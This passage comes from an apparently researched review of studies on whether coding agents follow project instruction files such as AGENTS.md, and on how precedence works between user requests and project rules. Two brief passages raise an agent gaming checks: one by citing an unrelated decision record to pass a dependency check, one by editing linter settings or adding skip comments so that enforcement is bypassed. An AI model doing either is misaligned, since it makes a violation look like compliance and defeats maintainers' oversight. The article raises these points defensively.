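| C, which never received the rules | 6 | 0 | 60% | 0% |

Agents A and B have the same accuracy, but a maintainer about to add an unusual rule should prefer B. Agent C gets 60% without reading anything.

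Against-prior accuracy can still include coincidental compliance. Rules are labeled against-prior based on what most of the nine models did, so up to four of them may have satisfied such a rule unprompted.

### Twelve models on the same rules

In the main experiment, 12 models each did 60 coding tasks three times. Each task spanned several user messages and came with 25 to 35 rules, of which 10 to 27 could be scored. Huang and colleagues spread the rules across the places where an agent receives instructions, including project files such as CLAUDE.md.

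Overall accuracy ranged from 72.1% for StepFun-3.5 to 85.9% for Claude Opus 4.7. Accuracy on against-prior rules ranged from 66.1% to 78.6%, and every model scored lower on these rules than overall, by 5.8 points on average. Overall accuracy includes the against-prior rules, which make up about half of the verdicts, so the gap between them and the remaining rules is larger, at about 12 points.

The size of the gap varied between models, so they rank slightly differently on the two measures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lower than GPT-5.5 on accuracy (82.5% vs. 83.1%) but higher on against-prior rules (78.5% vs. 77.0%), where it almost matched Opus 4.7.

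The pooled accuracy for rules in project files was 79.1%. By subject, agents followed rules about their output, such as which language to reply in, least often (70.9%) and numerical limits most often (82.6%). They failed rules that require an action at about the same rate as rules that forbid or cap something (23.8% and 20.8%). Because most of the rules required an action, 77.1% of the failures were omissions.

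These levels depend heavily on the judge. A language model, GPT-5.2, decided or helped decide 86.8% of the verdicts. Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 rejudge a sample of 200. Both models gave a clear verdict on 116 of these and agreed on only 62.1% of those. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.163. Changing the judge lowered one model's pass rate by 40 points and raised two others' by 33, though each shift rests on about ten verdicts. Results also varied between repetitions of the same task by an average of 15.6 points, more than the gap between the best and worst models.

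The 85.9% figure could therefore be quite different with another judge, and the order of models with adjacent scores is unreliable. The gap between the two measures has better support. Programs decided 5,013 of the verdicts without a model judge, and on those, every model still did worse on against-prior rules, by 13.1 points on average.

### Instruction files and real commits

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, studied 6,541 commits that agents made in 268 public repositories, rather than tasks designed for a benchmark. They matched each commit with the version of the instruction file in force at the time, which gave them 621 versions.

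Getting from those files to a compliance rate took several steps, and most of the instructions dropped out on the way.

| Instructions that remained | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates that a language model extracted from the files | 14,902 |
| Stated directly, not just implied by an example | 10,324 |
| Also describe a concrete action | 8,726 |
| Also leave evidence in what the agent produces | 6,552 |
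| Have a checking script that passed the researchers' tests | 4,123 |
| Applied to at least one later commit | 2,053 |

For each instruction, the researchers had a small code-writing model produce ten candidate scripts to check compliance and ten pairs of invented commits, with one commit in each pair that complied and one that didn't. They accepted a script if it classified at least two pairs correctly and its results largely matched those of a second script. They then used the accepted script to check real commits, based on the files before and after each commit, the commit message and the branch name.

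Agents followed the average instruction in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied. But they followed 54.4% of instructions in every applicable commit and 37.3% in none, leaving only 8.3% in between.

There is little evidence for any one instruction, since half of the instructions applied to three commits or fewer, and 26.3% applied to exactly one, where the rate has to be 0% or 100%. But small samples don't explain the split, because Voria and colleagues found that 86.2% of the instructions with at least five commits also had a rate of 0% or 100%. If agents followed every rule at random six times out of ten, only about 9% of the rules with five commits would have one of those rates.

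Agents may consistently obey some rules and ignore others, but faulty measurement could produce a similar pattern, because a script with a mistake tends to be wrong in the same way every time. When one of the researchers checked 94 accepted scripts by hand, only 67 (71.3%) correctly tested what the instruction required. The most common fault was treating an example as the rule. If an instruction file illustrates a naming convention with `get_user`, such a script might fail every commit that lacks a function with exactly that name. The scripts also read whole files, so someone else's old violation would count against an agent each time it edited that file.

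Other errors make agents look more compliant than they are. Most of the accepted scripts (62.3%) report compliance when a commit contains nothing relevant to the rule. The researchers filtered out commits that changed no file of the right type, but a commit can change a Python file without involving anything the rule covers. Nobody knows which kind of error is larger, so the true average could be above or below 59.8%.

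Compliance was low for instructions about the development process (34.0%), such as how to name branches, and about architecture (38.2%), but the samples were only 50 and 40 instructions. The architecture result wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The process result disappeared when they required at least three commits per instruction, which left only 14 instructions. Agents followed instructions about implementation details (63.6%) more often than instructions about testing (49.2%), and this difference held up throughout.

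The researchers also never observed what the agents would have done without the instruction, so some of the rules that agents always followed may describe what they do anyway.

### Rules the agent has to look up

Agents receive instruction files automatically but usually don't receive contribution guidelines that way. The SWE-CC benchmark tests agents on those guidelines. To build it, Dang and colleagues extracted 1,759 rules and kept the 823 that were mandatory and that a contributor's work could satisfy or break.

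Each rule has a checker function, a small program that reads the finished contribution and the *trajectory*, the record of everything the agent did, and returns the verdict. For SymPy's limit on the first line of a commit message, the function counts the characters in that line for every commit the agent made, so a line of 41 characters passes and one of 93 fails. Claude Opus 5 wrote the functions, and each was run against invented cases before use. Two people with professional experience then reviewed 150 of them and accepted 87.2%. Unlike the judge in Harness-IF, a checker function always returns the same verdict for the same run.

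The 500 tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real GitHub issues with tests that show whether a fix works. Agents also had to commit their work and write a pull request. Dang and colleagues ran four models in two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands. In half the runs, the agent received the web address of the project's documentation and a prompt to read it before starting, and in the other half it received a local file listing the rules.

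Agents given only the address broke 43.1% of the applicable rules. In the runs that fixed the issue, they broke an average of 7.7 of the 22.6 applicable rules, or about a third. There are too few unsuccessful runs to explain the difference, so Dang and colleagues probably used a different averaging method for each figure.

Agents tried to fetch the documentation in 28.9% of these runs but retrieved any of the rules in only 12.6%. Some agents cut off the output or failed to decode the page. In roughly seven out of eight runs, the agent satisfied more than half of the applicable rules without reading any of them in that session. Like agent C in the invented example, it relied mostly on its habits. It could also copy conventions from the surrounding code, and the models may have learned Django's published guide in training.

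When agents had the rules in a local file, compliance averaged about 66%, 8.75 points higher than in the half of the runs without the file. The gain depended partly on whether the agent opened the file. GPT-5.6 Luna in mini-SWE-agent always opened it and gained 15.8 points, while Kimi K2.5 in the same harness opened it in 42.6% of runs and gained 1.0 point. But agents opened it in 91.6% of runs overall, so most of the remaining violations came from agents that had the rule in their context.

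The gain was also very uneven across subjects, as these figures for OpenHands show.

| Subject of the rules | Compliance with the address only | Compliance with the rules supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Language and framework style | 84.2% | 85.9% |
| Tests | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Git and commit conventions | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| Documentation | 62.2% | 62.6% |
| Code quality | 41.5% | 54.4% |
| Pull requests and releases | 39.6% | 58.9% |

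Rules on programming style mostly match what models do anyway, so supplying the text of those rules made little difference. Supplying it made a large difference for rules on commit messages, because a model can't guess, for example, whether a project wants them in the past tense. For documentation rules, more than a third of the verdicts were violations with or without the text, which models' habits don't explain.

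Compliance was lowest for rules on AI-assisted contributions, but an agent working alone could not have avoided some of those violations. Eighteen of the checks, most of them for these rules, require something only a person can do, such as certifying that they have read and understood the change.

In runs that fixed the issue, 50.3% of the violations, such as running the tests the wrong way, occurred while the agent was working, before it packaged the final commit. Someone who reads only the finished patch would miss these. Dang and colleagues classify only 73 of the 823 rules as needing the trajectory for evidence. If they classified the violations the same way, a small group of procedural rules accounts for about half of them.

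Most of the checks only approximate their rule. The researchers class 294 as exact, and using only those changed no model's compliance rate by more than 4.7 points. Nearly half of the tasks (231 of 500) also come from Django.

### File length, position and long sessions

If agents break rules that are already in their context, the cause may be how the file presents them. Some practitioners recommend keeping a CLAUDE.md under about 300 lines. Research on long documents has found that models use information at the beginning and end better than information in the middle.

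McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested such advice with a configuration file that told the agent to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit system. In sessions without the file, agents wrote 1,669 functions and never added the comment, so compliance in the other sessions can't be coincidence.

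The main experiment used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on five tasks in a small web project. McMillan varied one feature of the files at a time and ran 50 sessions for each version.

| Feature | Versions | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7% and 64.0% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Lines 2, 63, 128, 187 and 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0% and 61.8% |
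| Number of files | One, two and four | 67.7%, 68.2% and 61.7% |
| Contradicting instruction in a second file | Absent and present | 63.7% and 64.1% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. For length and contradiction, a separate analysis favoured no effect over an effect by a factor of ten to twenty. The results for position and number of files are weaker and rule out only effects larger than about six points.

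Surprisingly, agents added `// @tracked` just as often when AGENTS.md contradicted that rule by forbidding comments inside functions unless they were documentation. Every function that followed the rule under test therefore broke the one in AGENTS.md. Shanto and colleagues found such contradictions in real repositories, and a steady compliance rate for one rule doesn't make them harmless.

The task affected how often agents followed the rule much more than the file did. Agents added the comment to 71.3% of functions when building an analytics page, but to 45.1% when reorganising an existing sidebar. The sidebar task was the only one that mainly involved changing existing code, so it isn't clear whether that caused the difference.

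Compliance also tended to fall during a session. On average, each further function lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6%. At that rate, an agent that starts at 80% compliance would be at about 69% after ten more functions. The actual decline was less regular. Much of it came within the first few functions, and it varied by task. When agents added a login system, compliance didn't decline steadily. On the analytics page, compliance in reusable interface components fell from 98% in the first three functions to 14% late in the session, but it stayed high in the files that define whole pages.

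McMillan noticed this pattern while analysing the data and hadn't planned to test for it, so it needs an independent test. It appeared in the same direction in a larger project and with Claude Opus 4.6. These sessions don't show why it happens. As a session goes on, the agent's context fills with its own code, including functions that lack the comment, and the agent may start to imitate them. Or the functions it writes late in a session may be of a different kind from the earlier ones.

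For files of up to 500 lines, the experiment gives maintainers no reason to expect better compliance from shortening the file or moving an important rule to the top. They may still prefer a short file because people have to read it too. The experiment tested only one very simple rule, and compliance with a rule that takes interpretation might depend more on the text around it.

### Why the rates differ

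The four studies seem to disagree by as much as 34 points, but they measured different things.

| Study | Did the agent have the rules in its prompt? | What was counted | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Yes | Rules per task, mostly judged by a language model | 72.1–85.9% |
| Dang and colleagues, address only | In about one run in eight | Applicable rules, judged by fixed programs | 51.8–63.8% |
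| Dang and colleagues, rules supplied | In most runs | The same | 56.9–71.2% |
| Voria and colleagues | Presumably | Average over instructions, judged by generated scripts | 59.8% |
| McMillan, main comparisons | Yes | Functions with the required comment | 60.0–68.2% |

Part of the difference between Harness-IF and the first set of SWE-CC runs comes from whether the agent had the rule at all. The rates also depend on the share of rules that agents satisfy by habit. Harness-IF includes many such rules and McMillan's experiment has none, which is one reason McMillan's rates are lower even though the rule is extremely easy to follow.

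The kind of action a rule requires may matter even more. Agents in the stale-file experiment by Xu and Wu matched the written convention in 90.1% of their choices, and the agents that Mohammadi and colleagues tested did so every time. Those rules settled a choice the agent had to make anyway, such as whether to use `print` or logging, and making the choice may have cued the agent to recall the rule. Writing a function doesn't require adding a tracking comment, running an extra test or filling in a section of a pull request, so the agent has to recall those rules without a cue. This would explain why compliance is high for style and low for procedure, but no study has tested it directly.

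How a study counts violations can greatly change its result. Ghimire and Damian found new violations in only 0.29% of the agent commits they checked, far fewer than the findings of Voria and colleagues would suggest. But Ghimire and Damian counted only violations that a commit introduced, and their rules forbade certain imports, which most commits have no reason to add. Voria and colleagues included rules that require something, and they judged the whole file. If an agent edits one line of a file that already breaks several rules, their method may count those failures, while Ghimire and Damian's would not.

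None of the four studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better. In McMillan's experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 added the comment to 82.0% of functions and Opus 4.6 to 54.9%, but Opus 4.7 also ran in a later version of Claude Code with different settings.

These models probably follow a rule that is in the prompt and goes against habit about two-thirds to four-fifths of the time. That rate is decent for a single rule, but violations add up over a whole file. If 20 rules apply to a task and the agent has an independent 80% chance of following each, it will break four on average and has only about a 1% chance of breaking none. Project rules therefore don't strictly constrain these agents, which behave more as if each rule were a consideration they sometimes overlook.

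### Rules that linters and tests can take over

A maintainer can have a program check some rules instead of relying on the agent to remember them. These rules must be *observable*, meaning that compliance leaves evidence that someone other than the agent can inspect.

Voria and colleagues used a strict version of this test because they had only the commits. An instruction to run the linter is clear, but the finished files don't show whether the agent ran it or happened to write tidy code. Only about a quarter of the clear, concrete instructions about building and running the project passed. Many more rules are observable with a trajectory, as in SWE-CC, because it records every command in order.

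For rules about procedure, it is often better to have the harness carry out the step than to monitor the agent. For example, a hook can run the tests before every commit, whether or not the agent remembers to. Voria and colleagues tentatively suggest moving conventions on commits and branches from the instruction file into hooks or continuous integration, a service that runs a project's checks on every proposed change. If procedure accounts for half of the violations, as in SWE-CC, this could prevent many of them.

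The payments library could hand over at least part of each of its four rules.

| Rule | What a program can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Store amounts as integer cents | Fail a test when the code stores an amount in another form | Code that no test covers |
| Add no new dependency without a decision record | Reject a pull request that adds a package but cites no accepted record | Whether anyone read the package's source code, as ADR 7 requires |
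| Run the full tests before committing | Run them and block the commit if any fail | Whether the tests are any good |
| Disclose AI assistance in pull requests | Reject a pull request without a disclosure | Whether the disclosure is accurate |

In each row, the program takes over the part that an agent is most likely to forget, but it can't ensure that the agent fulfills the rule's purpose. For example, an agent could pass the dependency check by citing a record about a different package, which is worse than forgetting because it looks like compliance.

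Style rules are the easiest to check fully automatically, since linters for them already exist. When a SWE-CC rule names a linter, the checker function runs it on the code before and after the agent's change and counts the new violations. A project with untidy old code can do the same, so that an agent is responsible only for the violations it adds. But agents break style rules least, so automating these checks helps less than it would for commit messages or pull requests, where a few lines of code can check a length or a missing section.

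The share of a typical rule set that programs could check is uncertain. Huang and colleagues used programs alone for 13.3% of their verdicts. Dang and colleagues wrote exact checks for 36% of their mandatory rules and approximate checks for the rest. Voria and colleagues obtained scripts for 28% of their candidate instructions, but some of the scripts were faulty. The studies chose their rules differently, but in all three, programs could check fewer than half of them exactly.

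An approximate check may be good enough for research, where its errors affect an average, but not for blocking somebody's work. The SWE-CC check for Django's past-tense rule would reject a commit that begins with "Doc'd", short for "documented", because the word isn't on its list. A project can have such a check issue a warning and leave the decision to a reviewer. Projects that have a model write their checks should also read them before using them. Reviewers rejected about one in eight of the functions that Opus 5 wrote for SWE-CC, and more than a quarter of the scripts from Voria and colleagues' much smaller model were wrong.

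When a linter enforces a project rule, a coding agent can usually still get around it by editing the linter's settings or adding a comment that makes the linter skip a line. Maintainers therefore need to review changes to those settings as carefully as changes to AGENTS.md.

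## Following the rules and completing the task

Even a rule that a program can enforce perfectly might not help the agent finish its task. Most benchmarks count a coding task as complete when the agent's final code passes a set of tests. An agent can pass them while breaking project rules, as in SWE-CC, where some correct patches violated project policy. Conversely, in *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark that scores agents on both the repair and a developer's engineering constraints, some runs met every constraint but failed to fix the issue.

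Aligning an agent to a project's rules is different from aligning it to the task's outcome, but the two might be connected. Many maintainers write instruction files because they expect an agent that knows the project's commands and conventions to write working code more often. Researchers can test this by giving an agent the same task with and without the file.

### Success with and without a file

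In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) ran four agents on two sets of Python tasks. SWE-bench Lite has 300 issues from 11 popular projects, none of which had an instruction file. The researchers built the other set, CTXBench, from 138 tasks in 12 less popular projects whose developers had written an instruction file. Agents worked without a file, with a file they had generated using the recommended command, or, on CTXBench only, with the developers' file. The table shows how often all the tests passed.

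| Tasks and file | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | Codex, GPT-5.2 | Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, no file | 59.9% | 56.6% | 47.7% | 31.1% |
| SWE-bench Lite, generated file | 58.7% | 54.4% | 47.6% | 32.4% |
| CTXBench, no file | 73.2% | 65.2% | 54.3% | 45.7% |
| CTXBench, generated file | 65.2% | 68.1% | 50.7% | 47.1% |
| CTXBench, developers' file | 70.3% | 68.1% | 55.8% | 53.6% |

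On CTXBench, files written by developers raised the success rate by just over two points on average, and generated files lowered it by just under two. Neither difference was statistically significant, and each CTXBench figure has a standard error of about four points.

Some accounts of this study are more negative than its current version because they rely on the first. Gloaguen and colleagues wrote in the February 2026 abstract that the files tend to reduce success, although in the same version they reported an average gain of 4% from developers' files. They now conclude only that the files don't improve performance.

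Only the runs with developers' files are relevant to project rules, because the generated files were a model's summary of the code and nobody with authority over the project had adopted them.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no effect on success in 288 scored runs on 17 tasks from three Python projects. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without a file and 55.6% with the project's AGENTS.md in its prompt, while Codex passed 58.8% without the file and 56.9% with it. When the agents could instead consult a set of reference pages as needed, Claude Code passed 55.6% and Codex 52.9%. But the experiment could have missed a large effect. According to Khatri's simulation, it had only a 57% chance of detecting a true difference of 30 points, and reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks.

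*Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did find a gain of 13.8 points on a selected subset of SWE-bench Verified. But random rules helped as much as rules chosen by experts, and prohibitions helped while directives such as "follow code style" hurt. The form of a rule may therefore have mattered more than its subject, so maintainers have little reason to credit the gain to their project's own conventions.

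### Why the instructions didn't produce more working code

The files did affect how the agents worked. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. That contrast exaggerates the file's influence, since projects that mention uv are also the ones that use it. But on the same tasks, agents with a file used more of the project's own tools, ran more tests and read more files than agents without one.

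This didn't help partly because much of the information was already in the repository. Overviews of the code didn't get agents to the relevant files any sooner. When the researchers deleted all other documentation, generated files raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the ones developers wrote. An instruction file may therefore help more in a project that has little other documentation.

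Khatri proposes another reason, that agents fail for lack of skill rather than lack of knowledge about the project. The evidence comes from runs that failed only one to four tests. One task, from a toolkit for cloud services, required code to refresh a login token in advance, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri tested this task and another near miss in 36 more runs, and the project's AGENTS.md never turned a failure into a pass. Claude Code passed the token task in two of three runs without the file, one of three with it and none with the reference pages.

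The explanation is plausible, but Khatri describes only four near misses to support it. The line between skill and knowledge is also less clear than the explanation suggests. A project could write down a design decision like "Refresh tokens before they expire", and an agent that had read it would probably have chosen the right approach. The experiment shows only that these three files didn't contain what the agents needed.

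*The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (Polandra, Higo and Kula, 2026) tested whether models could rebuild a library from its AGENTS.md file alone. Two models wrote these files for five small Python libraries, using all 31 combinations of five kinds of content, and then tried to rebuild the libraries from them. None of Gemma 4's 155 attempts passed all the original tests, while 13% of GPT-5.4's did.

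Each kind of content appeared in 80 of GPT-5.4's files. Files with steps for rebuilding the library led to 13 fully working versions, while files with implementation details led to 5. Implementation details included style conventions. Adding more kinds of content didn't reliably help. Each combination ran only once per library, so a few lucky runs could change the ranking. Rebuilding a library from an AI-written description is also very different from changing one under its maintainers' rules. If the result carries over at all, it suggests that telling an agent what to build helps it more than telling it how the code should look.

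### Why cost rises in one study and falls in another

In the study by Gloaguen and colleagues, generated files increased the average cost of running the model by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBench. Developers' files increased it by about 19%. But in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that Codex ran faster and produced less output with a project's AGENTS.md than without it. When Codex redid 124 small pull requests from 10 projects, the file reduced the median running time from 99 to 70 seconds (28.6%) and the median output by 16.6%. They didn't measure whether the code was correct, though they inspected 50 results to rule out empty or trivial changes.

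The two studies counted different things. Output is a small part of what a model processes, because the harness sends the whole prompt again at each step. Without the file, Codex read an average of 353,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per task and wrote 5,700. Median input rose by 3.4% with the file, so the bill for a typical task might hardly have changed. But average input and output both fell, as did the part of the input that the provider had already processed and charges less for, so the total bill for the 124 tasks would probably have fallen. Lulla and colleagues attribute much of the reduction in tokens to a small number of runs that used very many of them.

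Some disagreement remains, and the choice of agent doesn't explain it. Khatri describes one study as using Codex and the other Claude, but Gloaguen and colleagues ran both. In their study, the cost of running Codex with GPT-5.2, a close relative of the model Lulla and colleagues used, rose from $0.38 to $0.54 per CTXBench task with the developers' files.

A more likely explanation is that some instructions add work and others save it. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the material on testing from generated files, GPT-5.2's cost fell by 21% on CTXBench and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, with no significant change in success. A warning, by contrast, can save work. In Khatri's experiment, the AGENTS.md file for the opshin compiler warns that the full tests take more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran them 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it, and its average time fell from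 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. This result comes from only five tasks, wasn't statistically significant and didn't appear with Codex.

*Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026) describes a similar saving in an even smaller experiment by the Agentic AI Foundation. On the harder of its tasks, two of the five runs without a file lost time finding their way around the repository or ran a production build that nobody had requested. None of the runs with a file did either.

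The tasks may matter too. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of up to 100 lines in at most five files, and the instruction files they selected all covered conventions, architecture and the purpose of the project. They suspect that these files reduced how much Codex had to explore, but they hadn't yet analysed the runs. The finding that overviews don't speed up the search for relevant files counts against the idea. Nobody has run the same files on both sets of tasks, which would be the obvious way to settle it.

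### What passing the tests leaves out

CTXBench excludes many project rules from its scoring by design. Gloaguen and colleagues had an agent write most of the tests and told it not to make them depend on incidental choices, such as variable names, unless the task specified them. They then edited the tests for 25 of the 138 tasks by hand to remove excessive requirements. In one opshin test, they kept the check that an invalid command fails but removed the check on the wording of the error message.

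This makes sense for testing whether the code works, because many correct solutions differ in such details. But many project rules cover names and error messages.

The payments library's four rules show that a rule's purpose may have little to do with the tests for a new feature such as partial refunds.

| Rule | Likely effect on passing those tests | Others the rule protects |
|---|---|---|
| Store amounts as integer cents | Helps if a test would catch a rounding error | Developers whose code reads the stored amounts |
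| Add no new dependency without a decision record | None, or slight harm if the agent's own code has more bugs than the package | Merchants and customers, if a package is malicious |
| Run the full tests before committing | Helps if the agent then repairs what it broke | Contributors who build on the commit |
| Disclose AI assistance in pull requests | None | Reviewers deciding how closely to read |

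Tests also measure the code at one moment, so they miss how a consistent codebase makes changes easier for years. *ANCHOR* describes working patches that are harder to review and riskier to copy into an older release. The violations Yu and colleagues found in passing patches often concerned security checks and error handling, which the tests didn't exercise. *SWE-NFI* (2026) uses 92 automatic rules to score some qualities that ordinary benchmarks omit, such as maintainability. But its rules come from popular Python projects, so they measure general good practice more than adherence to one project's decisions.

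The extra cost therefore isn't necessarily waste. In dollars, developers' files raised costs most for GPT-5.2, by 16 cents per task. If a reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, 16 cents buys about ten seconds of it. A file that spared the reviewer one correction would easily pay for itself, even if it never helped the agent pass a test. None of these studies measured review, so it is unknown whether the files save reviewers any work.

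### What would show that a rule is useless

Maintainers could defend any rule by citing benefits that nobody has measured, so it should be possible to say what evidence would count against a rule. A rule is useless if the people it is meant to protect would be no worse off without it.

It is easier to judge whether a rule needs to be in the instruction file. Kearns suggests asking whether each instruction would change what the agent does. Kubo, a program written in Go, has an instruction that passes this test: run `make build` instead of `go build`. An experienced Go developer might choose `go build`, but it leaves out settings that Kubo needs. Maintainers can delete a line if agents behave the same way without it, though the rule may still matter for human contributors or for a later model that behaves differently.

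If the line changes behaviour, researchers still have to measure whether the rule achieves its purpose. To test a rule on consistent error handling, they could have agents write the same feature with and without the rule, then compare the time developers take and the mistakes they make when extending each version. To test whether a file makes review easier, *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) recommends comparing the same projects before and after they add one, because projects that write such files may differ from those that don't. A study that found no difference would count against the rule only if it was large enough to detect a difference that matters.

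Rules against rare disasters are the hardest to test this way. Suppose agents completed 138 independent tasks without the dependency rule and never installed a malicious package. The true risk could still be as high as about 2% per task, since the upper 95% limit after *n* trials with no incident is roughly 3/*n*. To show that the risk was below one in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 tasks without an incident. The attack recorded in ADR 7 is better evidence for such a rule than any of these benchmarks.

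The studies of instruction files can't show that any particular rule is useless, partly because only about half of a typical file is rules. A useful rule and a wasteful overview could cancel each other out. The researchers also compared having a file with not having one, rather than following its rules with breaking them. Sorting the runs by compliance afterwards wouldn't solve this, because agents may be more likely both to follow the rules and to pass the tests when the task is easy.

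A better design adds one rule at a time and scores both compliance with the rule and the outcome of the task. SWE-Gate (He et al.) came close to this. Models that were given the constraint fixed fewer bugs but produced more repairs that both fixed the bug and met the constraint. Functional tests alone would have made the constraint look harmful, but a maintainer who rejects repairs that violate it would have received more patches worth merging.

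## When a user's request conflicts with a project rule

A request conflicts with a project rule only if the agent can't satisfy both. A sample file on the AGENTS.md website includes a rule to add tests for changed code "even if nobody asked", and an agent can follow it while fixing a bug for a user. If the user adds "and leave the tests alone", the agent has to choose between the rule and the request. Precedence is the order of priority among conflicting instructions, and an agent may not follow the order its makers prescribe.

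### What the makers prescribe

The FAQ on the AGENTS.md website says that the instruction file closest to the edited code takes precedence, and that "explicit user chat prompts override everything".

The companies behind the agents mostly rank saved instructions that apply to every session. OpenAI does so for Codex, Anthropic for Claude Code, GitHub for Copilot, and Cursor's *Rules* for the Cursor editor. Only the first ranking in the table below includes the request in the current session.

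| Tool, and date of the statement | Order of precedence | The current request |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md, 6 September 2026 | The closest file wins | Overrides everything |
| Codex (OpenAI), 26 May 2026 | Closer files override earlier ones "because they appear later in the combined prompt" | Not ranked |
| Claude Code (Anthropic), 24 November 2026 | None. If two instructions contradict each other, "Claude may pick one arbitrarily" | Not ranked |
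| Copilot on the web (GitHub), 28 July 2026 | Personal, then repository, then organization | Not ranked |
| Copilot CLI (GitHub), 27 July 2026 | "does not define a general precedence order between these files" | Not ranked |
| Cursor, 14 August 2026 | Team, then project, then user | Not ranked |

Copilot on the web and Cursor rank a developer's saved preferences and the project's rules in opposite orders. If the saved preferences call for tabs and the project requires spaces, Copilot should use tabs and Cursor should use spaces. Claude Code could use either.

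GitHub ranks personal instructions above an organization's. This suits its examples, in which an organization wants replies in Spanish and one person prefers Portuguese, but GitHub also recommends organization instructions for security guidelines, and a personal preference would outrank those too. Cursor lets administrators enforce a team rule so that members can't switch it off, though it warns that "AI guidance should not be your only security control". In both products, the model receives all the instructions and has to apply the ranking itself.

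Microsoft's *Customize GitHub Copilot responses using instruction files* comes closer to ranking the user's request. It puts instructions that the user has typed into a chat menu or pinned to the conversation first, AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files fourth, and the organization's instructions last.

Sarajčić (2026) objects in *I don't want AGENTS.md* that the format standardises a filename but leaves each harness to decide how to combine and interpret the files. He develops a tool that doesn't use such files, so he has an interest in the argument, but the table supports him on precedence.

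### Authority levels for models

Model developers also publish rules about whose instructions take priority. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells a model to obey developers and users except when a request falls into certain harmful categories. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every instruction has an authority level, and that a model should "prioritize the letter and spirit of higher-authority instructions when conflicts arise". The first edition already ranked developers above users, in a line that Willison (2024) quotes in *OpenAI Model Spec, May 2024 edition*.

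A "developer" in this sense is whoever builds an application on the model, which is a different role from maintaining the repository. AGENTS.md and the user's request rank equally because both arrive as user messages, but the person running Codex can add a developer message, which ranks higher. Claude Code has a similar launch option that adds text to the system prompt. The user can therefore give a personal preference priority over the project's rules, but maintainers need more than an entry in AGENTS.md to give a rule priority over the user's request.

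Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude also ranks people by their role in the conversation. Anthropic's guidance generally counts for more than instructions from operators, who build products on Claude, and operators' instructions generally count for more than users'. It is not obvious where a maintainer who wrote CLAUDE.md last year fits in this ranking.

### What agents did in one pilot

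Huang and colleagues ran a small experiment on precedence alongside their main benchmark. They wrote four pairs of style rules that couldn't both be followed. In each session, an agent received the same task with one rule of a pair in one place, such as a project file, and the other in a different place, such as the user's message. They swapped the two rules in further sessions so that an agent's preference for a rule wouldn't be mistaken for a preference for where it appeared. A program checked which rule the agent had followed.

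The pilot had 916 runs with nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and 889 runs had a clear winner. The researchers summarised them with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each place *i* a strength β<sub>i</sub> and estimates the chance that it beats place *j* as

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

The last column of the table applies this formula to their estimates.

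| Place of the rule | Mean rank (1 is best) | Strength β | Chance that a rule in the user's message beats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project file | 2.22 | 0.65 | 49% |
| User's message | 2.22 | 0.60 | – |
| System prompt | 2.22 | 0.57 | 51% |
| Description of a tool | 3.78 | −0.53 | 76% |
| Description of a skill (a reusable set of instructions) | 4.56 | −1.29 | 87% |

When a user's instruction conflicted with a project file, agents were about equally likely to follow either one. This doesn't fit the AGENTS.md answer or the idea that agents obey whatever comes last in the prompt. The user's message comes last, but it only tied for first.

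The tie is imprecise. Five places make ten possible pairings, so each pairing had about 89 decisive runs if they were evenly spread. Even if the runs were independent, the margin of error would be about ten points in either direction, and they aren't fully independent because they repeat the same nine models and four conflicts. The average could also hide large differences between models. Huang and colleagues found the pooled order in only six of the nine models when they analysed each separately, and they call it a tendency, not a universal hierarchy. They mention a further 648 runs in which the stronger group of places won 89% of the time, but they didn't keep the individual results.

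The gap between the top three places and the other two is better supported, because it remained when any one model or any one conflict was left out. This gap is a reason to put a rule in AGENTS.md rather than in a tool's description.

The pilot is less informative about a rule like the payments library's second one. The conflicts were about style, so it did not matter who had the authority to decide. The program recorded which rule the agent followed but not whether the agent pointed out the conflict. The models were already old when the paper appeared in July 2026.

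Agents don't reliably follow users' instructions even when no project rule conflicts with them. In the main benchmark, agents followed 54.5% of the rules in the user's message. Those rules all went against the models' habits, but compliance with such rules averaged about 72% across the benchmark. The user's message contained different rules from the other locations, so the lower rate may not be due to where the rules appeared.

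### Standing and waiver

None of these orders accounts for the user's standing. "Skip the decision record" is the same text in the same kind of message whether a maintainer or a first-time contributor types it.

Standing can also be partial. To *waive* a rule is to lift it for one case, and to change it is to alter it for everyone, so a project may let a person do the first but not the second. Suppose the payments library has three maintainers. Any one of them can waive the dependency rule for a single package, but changing the rule takes two. Four people make different requests about the small package for retrying refund calls:

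- A *maintainer* asks the agent to add the package without a decision record and mentions having read its source code.
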